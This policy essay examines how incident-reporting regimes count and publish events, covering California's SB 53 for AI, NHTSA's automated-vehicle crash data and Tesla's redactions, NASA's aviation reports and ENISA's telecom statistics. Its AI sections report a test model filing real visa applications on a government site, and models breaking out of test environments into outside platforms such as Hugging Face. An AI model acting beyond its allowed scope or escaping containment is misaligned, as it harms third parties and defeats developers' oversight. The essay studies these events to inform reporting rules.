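In October, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it had been testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one of them. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

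This episode almost certainly falls outside SB 53's definition. It caused no injury, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model tried to deceive Anthropic or get around its monitoring. The model seems to have completed its task in the wrong place. The episode is a much weaker case than the Hugging Face break-in, but it shows that a test can affect a real government system for months.

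Under a wider definition, Cal OES would also have to decide how to count events like the visa applications. They could be one incident, since a single fault in the test seems to explain them, or two, one for each month, or 20, one for each application. SB 53 doesn't say how to divide events into incidents, so the same facts could produce very different totals.

### How the total could be zero

Within days of OpenAI's breakout, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones, and none of the three triggered California's law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). By November, the Governor's office was referring to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

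Cal OES could report a total of zero for 2026 even if every developer obeyed the law and the agency made no mistakes. The total may be higher, because a company could have filed a report that nobody outside the state government knows about. But a zero would not necessarily mean that the news from 2026 was wrong, or that companies hid incidents they had to report.

In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for the AI Act agree to look for serious incidents in outside sources, such as media reports and incident databases, and to let third parties report them. They must notify the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and later explain the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, which fell below the reporting threshold in the company's home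 state. However, GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) finds gaps in both systems. The public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, breached firms and government evaluators, which suggests that under-reporting could persist even under a broader rule.

### Proposals to count more events

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Constantin reports that OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as behavior in which a model might get past another organization's security and expose that organization's private data. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

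The part about training would close a gap in SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one that *was* trained past the computing threshold. A model that misbehaves early in its training might not be a frontier model yet. The part about evaluation changes less than it seems to, because the present definition of an incident already covers models that a developer hasn't released. For the Hugging Face break-in, the important change is that the proposal requires neither injury nor deception.

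Newsom's order of 18 September told the Government Operations Agency, which oversees state administrative departments, to consult Cal OES and national experts and recommend changes to the state's AI laws by 16 November. Among other things, the agency had to consider whether the definition of a critical safety incident should include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. SB 53 already covers loss of control that causes injury, so to include more incidents the state would have to weaken or drop the injury condition. It would also have to define "loss of control", which the Act doesn't do.

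Arnold and Llerena are wary of relying on the term "loss of control" because it is hard to define. They think loss of control should be sufficient for a report but not necessary. They would instead focus on the events most likely to change what the government or public believes about AI risks, such as unexpected behavior, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. GovAI recommends including near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

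These rules would treat the two events of 2026 differently:

| Rule | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | No, according to the state | Almost certainly not |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes | Probably not, since the model used an ordinary form and the department reported no compromise |
| Loss of control, as in Newsom's order | Yes | Depends on whether an unrequested action is enough |
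| GovAI's proposal | Yes | Probably |

OpenAI's wording would thus cover the company's own best-known incident but probably not Anthropic's. It also wouldn't cover a model that escaped its developer's control but affected only that developer's systems.

According to the Governor's summary, the Government Operations Agency's report of 18 November recommends that California "expand safety incident reporting" and set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends letting the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The incident recommendation fits the order's general direction, but the summary doesn't propose a new definition, and the effect on the yearly total will depend on the exact wording.

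Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover more than frontier models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another. The worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. A definition that still required a frontier model would exclude such an attack, no matter how the four kinds of incident were changed.

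### Objections to a wider definition

One objection is that new rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's stronger safeguards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that smaller competitors may find such costs harder to absorb. This is a good argument against requiring expensive monitoring from every developer, but a weaker one against wider reporting. A report to Cal OES has only four required items, and Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can cover more events when it requires so little information about each. They suggest that a developer could send a simple notice first, and the details after dealing with the incident, if a quick report would interfere with the response.

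Another objection is that broad reporting would produce a lot of paperwork and few useful warnings. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued for focusing on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. He was discussing a proposed federal database, but the California Report similarly warns against reporting systems that require too much. This is a reason not to collect every unintended action by every model, but a weaker reason to leave out successful break-ins at other companies, which are serious and easy to recognize.

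Thierer also warned that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits. A representative of the Future Society, an AI policy organization, replied in the same article that taking part in a reporting system could help a company show in court that it had acted reasonably. Bonta's lawsuit gives companies some reason to worry, although he could have sued without a report because the break-in was already public. SB 53 keeps incident reports from journalists but doesn't bar the Attorney General from using them. GovAI proposes testing safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection in return for candid, early reports.

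### What can change before the next report

Some improvements don't need a new law. In a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues, one of whom, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES, list triage of AI incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. Triage means sorting reports so that the most important get attention first. Cal OES could decide which public reports deserve a review and what to do with a developer's filing about an event just below the threshold. But the agency can only sort the reports it receives, and Singer and colleagues also say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

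The federal government may collect some of that information. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The process could cover events that California's definition leaves out, but the public might not learn any more about them.

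The Legislature would have to change the definition itself, because SB 53 gives Cal OES no general power to revise it by regulation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has pledged to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)), but that will be too late for the incidents of 2026. New York and Illinois share the definition, so if California alone widens it, an event could count as an incident in California but not in the other two states.

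## How federal crash data name the company but withhold some fields

California's yearly report will combine incidents and leave out the companies' names. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), instead publishes a separate row for each report it receives of a crash involving an automated vehicle, and each row names the company. The company can ask NHTSA to withhold three of the fields.

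NHTSA has collected these reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order (SGO). As under SB 53, companies have to report on their own products, and some worry about what competitors could learn. For most of a year, Tesla withheld its descriptions of every crash involving its robotaxis (self-driving taxis). It released them all in May 2026, so we can check what outsiders had been missing.

### Who reports, and why

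The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving in at least some conditions. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human driver has to pay attention the whole time. Tesla reports its robotaxis as automated driving systems, but reports Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which it sells to car owners, as driver assistance.

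The order applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it, which numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order's paperwork approval. NHTSA expects about 3,700 new reports of driver-assistance crashes and 5,400 of automated-driving crashes each year. Cal OES will probably never receive nearly that many filings.

NHTSA uses the reports to look for safety defects, which can lead to an investigation and a recall. It calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and has declined to make it a tool for comparing companies.

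### From the crash to the public file

A company's duty to report begins when it has "notice" of a crash. Notice can come from any source, including a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, even if the company hasn't verified the information. This avoids the doubt under SB 53 about when a developer has "discovered" an incident.

The automation must also have been in use at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash because the driver took over or the system disengaged just before impact.

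The deadline depends on how serious the crash was. The company has five calendar days if:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user"
- an air bag deployed
- a vehicle had to be towed away (automated driving systems only)

Companies do not have to report less serious crashes involving driver assistance. For automated driving systems, a company must report a less serious crash by the 15th of the following month if it expects more than $1,000 in property damage. It must also report crashes with less damage if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object.

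A company can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful crash reporting, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. If it learns something materially new about a crash on the five-day track, it must file an update by the 15th of the next month, but it doesn't have to look for more information. SB 53 allows such updates but doesn't require them.

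Two Tesla crashes show how this works. *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), from the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, describes a robotaxi that hit a tree stump at 2 mph in May. No other vehicle was involved, so Tesla had to report the crash however small the damage. If Tesla knew about the crash in May, the report was due by 15 June. In Austin in June, an SUV reversed into another robotaxi, which had to be towed, so Tesla had only five days to report it. The public could read about both crashes by 20 July.

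NHTSA posts the reports as spreadsheets, which it updates monthly. According to its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, each row includes the company, the make and model, the month of the crash, the type of road, what the vehicle collided with and a narrative. NHTSA removes personal information, such as the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. It adds five fields of its own, including the date of submission and a code that links reports about the same crash. It otherwise reproduces what the company wrote, except for anything the company has claimed as confidential.

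### The three fields that a company can withhold

The SGO lets a company claim that up to three fields contain confidential business information (CBI), meaning commercial information that federal law allows an agency to keep from the public:

- **Automation version:** the name of the version of the system in the vehicle.
- **Operating conditions:** whether the vehicle was within its "operational design domain", the roads, weather and other conditions that the system is designed for.
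- **Narrative:** the company's description of what happened before, during and after the crash.

NHTSA decided in advance that nothing else on the form can be CBI, because police forces and existing crash databases already make such information widely available. A company therefore knows before it files that its name, the speed and the injuries will become public, whereas SB 53 has no comparable list of what can and can't be confidential.

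To claim confidentiality, the company ticks a box beside each field it wants withheld. For the version and the operating conditions, ticking the box withholds the whole answer. For the narrative, the company must also put brackets around the words it considers confidential, or the claim is invalid. It must then email NHTSA's chief counsel a letter of justification, a certificate, and complete and redacted copies of the report. NHTSA tells companies that claims should be "narrowly tailored".

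If the company files its confidentiality claim properly, NHTSA withholds the information until the chief counsel decides whether it is confidential. The order sets no deadline for that decision, so a company that follows the procedure can keep a narrative out of the public file for a long time. NHTSA also can't share the withheld information with state governments.

Readers can see which company withheld which field. Withheld fields carry the label "[REDACTED, MAY CONTAIN CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION]", according to NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions*. The label doesn't distinguish confidentiality claims that the chief counsel has accepted from those still pending.

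### What changed in June 2025

NHTSA first issued the order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and reduced what companies have to report:

| Situation | Earlier rule | Rule since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist involved | Report within one day and update within ten | Report within five days and update if there is something new |
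| Driver-assistance crash where the only trigger is a tow-away | Report within five days | No report |
| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Report every crash | Report if damage should exceed $1,000, or if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
| Month without a crash | Confirm that there is nothing to report | No report |
| Crash that concerns several companies | Each company reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

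*Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026) gives NHTSA's reasons for easing its reporting rules. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. Duplicate reports had little value for investigators and sometimes confused them. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319.

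These reductions in reporting are reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but some of them make the public file harder to interpret. When companies had to confirm that a month had been free of crashes, a reader could in principle tell a clean record from a missing report, but now the two look the same.

NHTSA designed the limit on minor crashes to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. Those cases tend to reflect well on the automated vehicle, so the remaining reports may make automated vehicles look at fault more often than they are. Totals from before and after June 2025 also aren't comparable, and NHTSA keeps the older files in a separate archive.

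The order lapses on 24 April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the amendment, unless the agency renews or replaces it. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation but has left it unchanged in the meantime. In its May 2026 notice, the agency rejected proposals for near-miss reporting, more detailed road data and independent verification, mostly because they would burden companies or delay reports.

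### NHTSA's warnings about its own data

NHTSA warns that some companies detect crashes better than others. Some manufacturers receive data from the car almost immediately after a crash. Others may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. A company with better monitoring can therefore appear to have more crashes, and NHTSA cautions against assuming that the data are statistically representative.

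For example, Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests consumer products, drew on a federal investigation in its comments to NHTSA to describe two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it hadn't designed that program to report crashes. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any manufacturer that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to identify and report crashes, but NHTSA kept its definition of notice.

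A single crash can also appear in several rows, so the number of rows is not a reliable count of crashes. This happens when a company files updates or when two companies report different information about the same crash. NHTSA's linking code helps match these rows, but it may be missing or wrong if a company entered the vehicle identification number incorrectly.

Finally, companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so the file can't be used to calculate a crash rate. In the May 2026 notice, NHTSA refused to add mileage because doing so would change the program's focus, and said it could ask for the figure during an investigation. The public can't demand the figure and has to look for it elsewhere.

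### Tesla's robotaxi crashes before the release

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Until May 2026, it claimed the narrative of every robotaxi crash as confidential business information (CBI), while Waymo, Zoox and other automated-vehicle operators published detailed accounts.

Outsiders could still estimate a crash rate using the published fields. By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported an estimate by Electrek that the robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as human drivers. Electrek divided about 800,000 paid miles by 14, so every crash counted equally, regardless of who caused it.

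In May 2026, Tesla filed new versions of its old reports without the confidentiality claims on the narratives. There were 17 crashes by then, from July 2025 to March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes each one, and the table compares two of them.

| Field | Fence crash | Bus crash |
|---|---|---|
| Company and vehicle | Tesla, 2026 Model Y | Tesla, 2026 Model Y |
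| City and month | Austin, July 2025 | Austin, January 2026 |
| Collided with | Fixed object | Bus |
| Speed before the crash | 8 mph | 0 mph |
| Worst result | Minor injury, no hospital treatment | Property damage |
| Automated driving system engaged | Yes | Yes |
| Person operating the vehicle | Blank, or someone in the car | Blank, or someone in the car |
| Narrative before May 2026 | Withheld | Withheld |
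| Narrative since May 2026 | A remote operator took over, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence | A city bus, turning right, sideswiped the robotaxi while it waited at a red light |

The public fields for the bus crash already showed that the Tesla was stationary, so a careful reader would have suspected that the bus caused the crash. But anyone reading the public fields for the fence crash would have thought that Tesla's software had driven into a fixed object, when a person was driving the car remotely.

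### Two crashes under remote control

In the fence crash, the robotaxi had stopped at the side of a street and wouldn't move forward. The safety monitor, a Tesla employee in the car, asked for help. A remote operator increased the car's speed before it went up the curb, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In January 2026 another safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator drove the car into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers.

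The form has a field for the type of driver or operator, and one option is a remote operator. Tesla didn't choose that option for either crash. It first did so after the Houston crash in May 2026, when a remote operator was trying to get a robotaxi out of a dead-end road. So before the release, the narrative was the only part of either report that revealed the remote driving, and Tesla had withheld it. A regulator could reduce this problem by putting the most important facts in fields that companies can't claim as confidential, and then checking that companies fill them in.

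These crashes don't show how safe remote driving is. The reports cover only crashes, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek observed. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over without incident.

### What the release said in Tesla's favor

The narratives were more favorable to Tesla than its critics might have expected. In eight of the 17 crashes, another road user ran into the robotaxi, and in six of those eight the robotaxi was stationary. For example, an SUV crept into it from behind at one red light, and a pedicab clipped its mirror at another.

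In six more crashes, the automated system hit a stationary object: a chain across a parking lot entrance, a trailer hitch, a wooden pole, a parked tow truck, and, in two cases, a curb. One of the curb crashes followed a puncture. The remaining three crashes were the two under remote control and a collision with a dog, which ran away afterward.

Electrek, which had often criticized the redactions, concluded that the automated system wasn't at fault in most of the crashes. The sorting above supports this, since the system drove into an object in only six of the 17. But a passenger may not care whether Tesla's software or Tesla's employee hit the fence, and other road users caused slightly fewer than half of the crashes.

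The release also helps explain the two injuries, which the public fields had already shown were minor. The narratives revealed that the one person who went for medical evaluation was a safety monitor whose car an SUV had hit from behind. The other injury came from the fence crash. So the automated system didn't injure anyone by driving into something, though Electrek asks whether its caution makes other drivers more likely to hit it.

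None of this changed the number of crashes or the miles driven. Correcting the February estimate would take more than a subtraction, because a fair comparison would also have to exclude crashes in which human drivers were hit through no fault of their own.

The narratives are still Tesla's own account, and NHTSA doesn't verify them before publication. In Tesla's narrative of the June 2026 crash in Austin, the robotaxi came to a stop before an SUV reversed into it, but another field in the same report lists the robotaxi's movement as "Backing". If Tesla had withheld the narrative, readers would have seen only the version that made its car look worse, with no sign that it needed checking.

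### Driver-assistance crashes, still withheld

Tesla changed its policy only for its robotaxis. It still withholds almost all the narratives for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which are in far more cars and have been involved in fatal crashes.

Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026, analyzes NHTSA's files and finds that Tesla withheld 99.9% of its driver-assistance narratives and nearly always withheld the software version and operating conditions. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld essentially none of their narratives.

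Electrek also attributes about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports to Tesla, or nearly 4,000 crashes. That would put the industry's total since 2021 at about 4,700, which is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's figure of roughly 3,700 reports a year. NHTSA describes its figure as consistent with recent filings. Electrek may have counted crashes rather than reports, or used a different period. The total needs checking, but the finding about redactions doesn't depend on it. Tesla's large share also doesn't show that its system is more dangerous. Electrek believes Tesla's customers drive more miles with driver assistance than any other company's, and Tesla's cars are also good at reporting their own crashes.

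Outsiders can recover some of the withheld information from the public fields, which include the city, month, time, vehicle and speed. Electrek converts the time to the local time zone, searches local news for a fatal crash that fits, and checks that no other crash that month fits. It had matched nine fatal crashes by mid-October. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches in November.

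The public learned something new from some of these matches. In Moraine, Ohio, a car killed a motorcyclist at an intersection, and news reports described it only as a sedan. The federal row listed it as a Tesla Model X with driver assistance engaged. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck hit a Tesla stopped in a traffic lane on an interstate, killing the Tesla's driver. State troopers couldn't explain why the car was there. Tesla's report listed driver assistance as engaged and the car's speed as 0 mph.

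A speed of 0 mph could describe a robotaxi waiting at a red light, which suggests that the Tesla did nothing wrong, or a car stopped in fast traffic, which raises the question of whether the system stopped it. Only a narrative could begin to distinguish the two cases. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes of the second kind and notes that Tesla redacted the reasons for both.

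Matching a report to a news story doesn't show that driver assistance caused the crash. "Engaged" can mean the system was on 25 seconds before the crash but the driver had since taken over. The narrative might well help Tesla here, as it did with the robotaxis.

### The competitive-harm argument

*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on public access to government records, to obtain more of the crash data. Tesla opposed the release, arguing that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, which could harm it financially, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*.

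The argument is most plausible for the software version. A competitor with thousands of narratives, each labeled with a version, could work out which update had fixed a problem and which problems remained. The argument is much less plausible for a narrative that describes only a truck hitting a stationary car. Other manufacturers publish their narratives, but they have filed far fewer reports, so competitors would learn less from them.

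Tesla mostly won. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., found that the hardware and software versions and the crash narratives were confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 6 April 2026). The judge also found that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the operating-conditions data would cause such harm.

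So the judge accepted secrecy for the narrative, the most informative field for outsiders, but was unconvinced about secrecy for what is essentially a yes-or-no answer on whether the crash happened within the conditions the system was designed for. That answer is still useful, because if many crashes happened outside those conditions, readers could ask why the system had let drivers use it there.

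The ruling allows secrecy but doesn't require Tesla to ask for it. About a month later, Tesla published the robotaxi narratives. This weakens the claim that narratives are always too valuable to release, though 17 short accounts reveal less than thousands would.

Tesla also seeks confidentiality for follow-up information it sends NHTSA. When the agency requested data in March 2026 about eight reported incidents, Tesla asked the chief counsel six days later to protect everything it had marked as confidential in its reply (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026)). NHTSA often responds to complaints that crash reports lack detail by pointing out that it can investigate further, but the public may not see what it finds.

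### Objections to the redactions

Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may deserve protection, but it wants "a heavy presumption of transparency" for crashes on public roads, with companies keeping the account of what happened secret only in rare cases. It reasons that these crashes put other people at risk and that police often write public reports about them. NHTSA used much the same reasoning to rule out confidentiality for the rest of the form, but didn't apply it to the narrative.

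NHTSA replied in May that federal law limits what it can release and that it had already restricted what companies can claim. It also promised to keep reviewing whether it could publish more of the withheld information.

In a letter of 16 June, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it allows Tesla to redact "all details" of its crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They argued that the agency seemed to have the power to reject Tesla's claims but did not use it. They also wanted companies to disclose miles traveled, fleet size, and incidents without a crash, such as sudden stops and interference with emergency vehicles. They gave NHTSA until 6 July to answer.

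Tesla can withhold only three fields, and the others were enough for Electrek to identify individual crashes, so "all details" is an exaggeration. The question about rejecting claims is better, but the letter doesn't mention the April ruling. NHTSA argued in that case to keep the data confidential, so it evidently agreed with at least some of Tesla's claims. The chief counsel would find it hard to reject similar claims now unless the agency changed its position on competitive harm.

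The senators asked for mileage because Tesla has claimed that Full Self-Driving is many times safer than a human driver. According to the letter, Tesla counts a crash only if the system was active within five seconds of it, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Tesla also compares its own air-bag crashes with a federal category that includes less severe ones. Outsiders can't test such claims with crash reports alone, and withholding the narratives makes testing them even harder.

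### The audit of late reports

Even a complete narrative is of little use if it arrives months late. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of whether Tesla was reporting crashes on time, covering an estimated 2.6 million vehicles (NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025)). The agency had found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crash, although the rules then in force required companies to report within one or five days of receiving notice of a crash.

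In September the agency sent Tesla a list of more than 100 suspect reports and asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash and why the report had taken so long (NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)). It also asked about system outages, faulty communication modules in the cars, and the meaning of "Internal Data Process Review", which Tesla had given as the source of its information in some reports. The agency had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes that it never reported, and it asked for a list of any such cases. Tesla's answers were due on 6 November 2025.

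Outsiders could have noticed many of the delays, because each public row gives the month of the crash and the date the company submitted the report. But they couldn't have told which reports missed the deadline, because it runs from the day the company had notice of the crash, and NHTSA had to ask Tesla for that date.

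## How other confidential reporting systems publish their findings

NHTSA publishes individual crash reports under the company's name, which SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES do. Some other agencies have a task closer to California's, because they receive reports in confidence and must publish something useful without revealing who was involved. NASA publishes accounts of aviation incidents with names removed. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes statistics on telephone and internet failures. A US law on cyberattacks calls for quarterly public reports, but the government hasn't finished the rule that would require companies to file incident reports.

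### NASA's accounts without names

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

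The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, funds it, but NASA runs it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognized people would be reluctant to trust a system run by the agency that could punish them.

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports, a little over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots and the rest from private pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and others. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month.

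Filing is voluntary, but the FAA rewards it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* quotes an FAA circular that says the agency will not fine people or suspend their certificates for an inadvertent violation if they report it to NASA within 10 days of committing or discovering it. The offer doesn't cover crimes, accidents, violations that reveal a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

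A report then goes through several steps:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days and look for urgent hazards.
2. They combine it with any other reports of the same event.
3. If they select it for fuller analysis, an analyst classifies the event with standard codes and may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA removes the identifying information and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing.
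5. The finished record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

Public records in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System keep the reporter's narrative without the identifying details. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, written when the system had collected 1.4 million reports, states that the system had never revealed a reporter's identity. The total has since passed 2.3 million.

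NASA shares what it learns from reports throughout the year. When a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts an organization that can fix it, without identifying the reporter. It sent 36 of these alerts in February 2026. It also publishes a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, with excerpts from reports on a theme such as icing or time pressure. Anyone can search the report database.

Some alerts have led to specific fixes. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for pavement in use. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and arranged to correct them. A third alert, about ramp procedures in Charlotte, turned out to concern a single controller who had given a crew the wrong instructions. In each case, NASA named the airport or navigation beacon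 in its briefing, but not the person who reported the problem.

NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential activities during critical stages of a flight. NASA is assessing its own program here, and it acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen. The alerts are better evidence of the program's effect, because the organizations that received them described what they would change.

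The database is much weaker as a source of statistics. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* notes that NASA doesn't verify the reports. The FAA warns that many people never file, and that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from flight recorder data. InvestigateWest, a nonprofit newsroom, reported some years ago that the staff fully processed only 20 percent of reports and that funding had been flat since 1997. That share may have changed, but analysts still choose which reports enter the database. If the database has twice as many records about icing as about fatigue, icing isn't necessarily twice as common.

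### ENISA's totals without names

Telecom operators in the EU must report significant security incidents to their national authorities, which send ENISA a summary each year. For incidents in 2024, the legal basis was Article 40 of the European Electronic Communications Code. "Security incident" has a broad meaning here, and nearly all the cases are service outages.

ENISA then publishes the combined results. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) covers 188 incidents from 28 countries and describes its contents as "anonymised and aggregated information", the same wording as SB 53 apart from the spelling. The report is therefore a good example of what Cal OES could produce if it had more incidents.

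The national authorities give ENISA the services affected, the cause, and details such as a short description and the equipment involved. They can also look up specific incidents in ENISA's database, CIRAS. The public gets the yearly report and an online tool for making charts, neither of which identifies the country or the operator.

ENISA measures the size of an outage in "user hours", the number of users affected multiplied by the number of hours. The report's main figures are as follows:

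| Root cause | Incidents, 2023 | Incidents, 2024 | Million user hours lost, 2023 | Million user hours lost, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 96 | 113 | 3,439 | 548 |
| Human errors | 32 | 35 | 181 | 402 |
| Natural phenomena | 12 | 25 | 72 | 605 |
| Malicious actions | 16 | 15 | 214 | 184 |
| Total | 156 | 188 | 3,906 | 1,743 |

The number of incidents rose by a fifth, but the user hours lost fell by more than half. Losses from system failures fell by 2,891 million user hours, more than the whole decline, while losses from human errors doubled and losses from natural phenomena rose eightfold. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks are probably becoming more resilient, but a few enormous failures in 2023 could explain this pattern without any general improvement. Readers can't check which explanation is right because the report doesn't give the size of individual incidents.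 The rise in incidents is also hard to interpret, because most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years.

This format still reports causes by category, which can help a regulator set priorities. Among the human errors in 2024, 14 cable cuts led to 17 million lost user hours, while 13 faulty software changes or updates led to 341 million. A regulator with limited staff should probably pay more attention to how operators install updates than to careless digging. But operators trying to avoid a similar software failure will find nothing about what went wrong in those 13 cases.

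Readers also have little protection against ordinary mistakes. The report counts 65 failures by third parties in 2024. According to its summary, that was up 25% from 52 in 2023, but according to a later chapter, it was up more than 70% from 38. Nothing else in the report shows which 2023 figure is right.

### An Austrian critic of the EU figures

The NIS2 directive replaced the telecom code's reporting rules in October 2024 and covers many other critical sectors. According to ENISA, organizations must send a national authority or incident response team an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. ENISA also publishes anonymized statistics from these reports through CIRAS.

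In CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl concludes that ENISA's incident statistics are not fit for decision making. He works at Austria's computer emergency response team and is one of the people the statistics should help. System failures had long been the main cause of incidents, but in 2025 malicious actions suddenly overtook them, and ENISA didn't explain why. Lendl compares this to announcing, without taking questions, that half of all emergency hospital treatments now result from violence.

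Attackers may have become more active, or voluntary reporting may have risen, since voluntary reports in Austria's data involve malicious activity much more often than mandatory ones. Lendl also suspects that countries report at very different rates. If so, a small country with a low reporting threshold could contribute more incidents than a large one, and the EU total would mostly reflect that country's rules.

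His proposed fixes would keep the countries anonymous. ENISA could show how reports per head vary across the 27 member states without naming them, and could separate causes by type of report. It could also line up each country's figures by the month when NIS2 took effect there, to show any jump caused by the new rules. On 26 May 2026, EU governments, the Commission and ENISA took a step toward more uniform data by adopting common reporting templates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network and Information Security Cooperation Group adopted common templates for incident reporting*.

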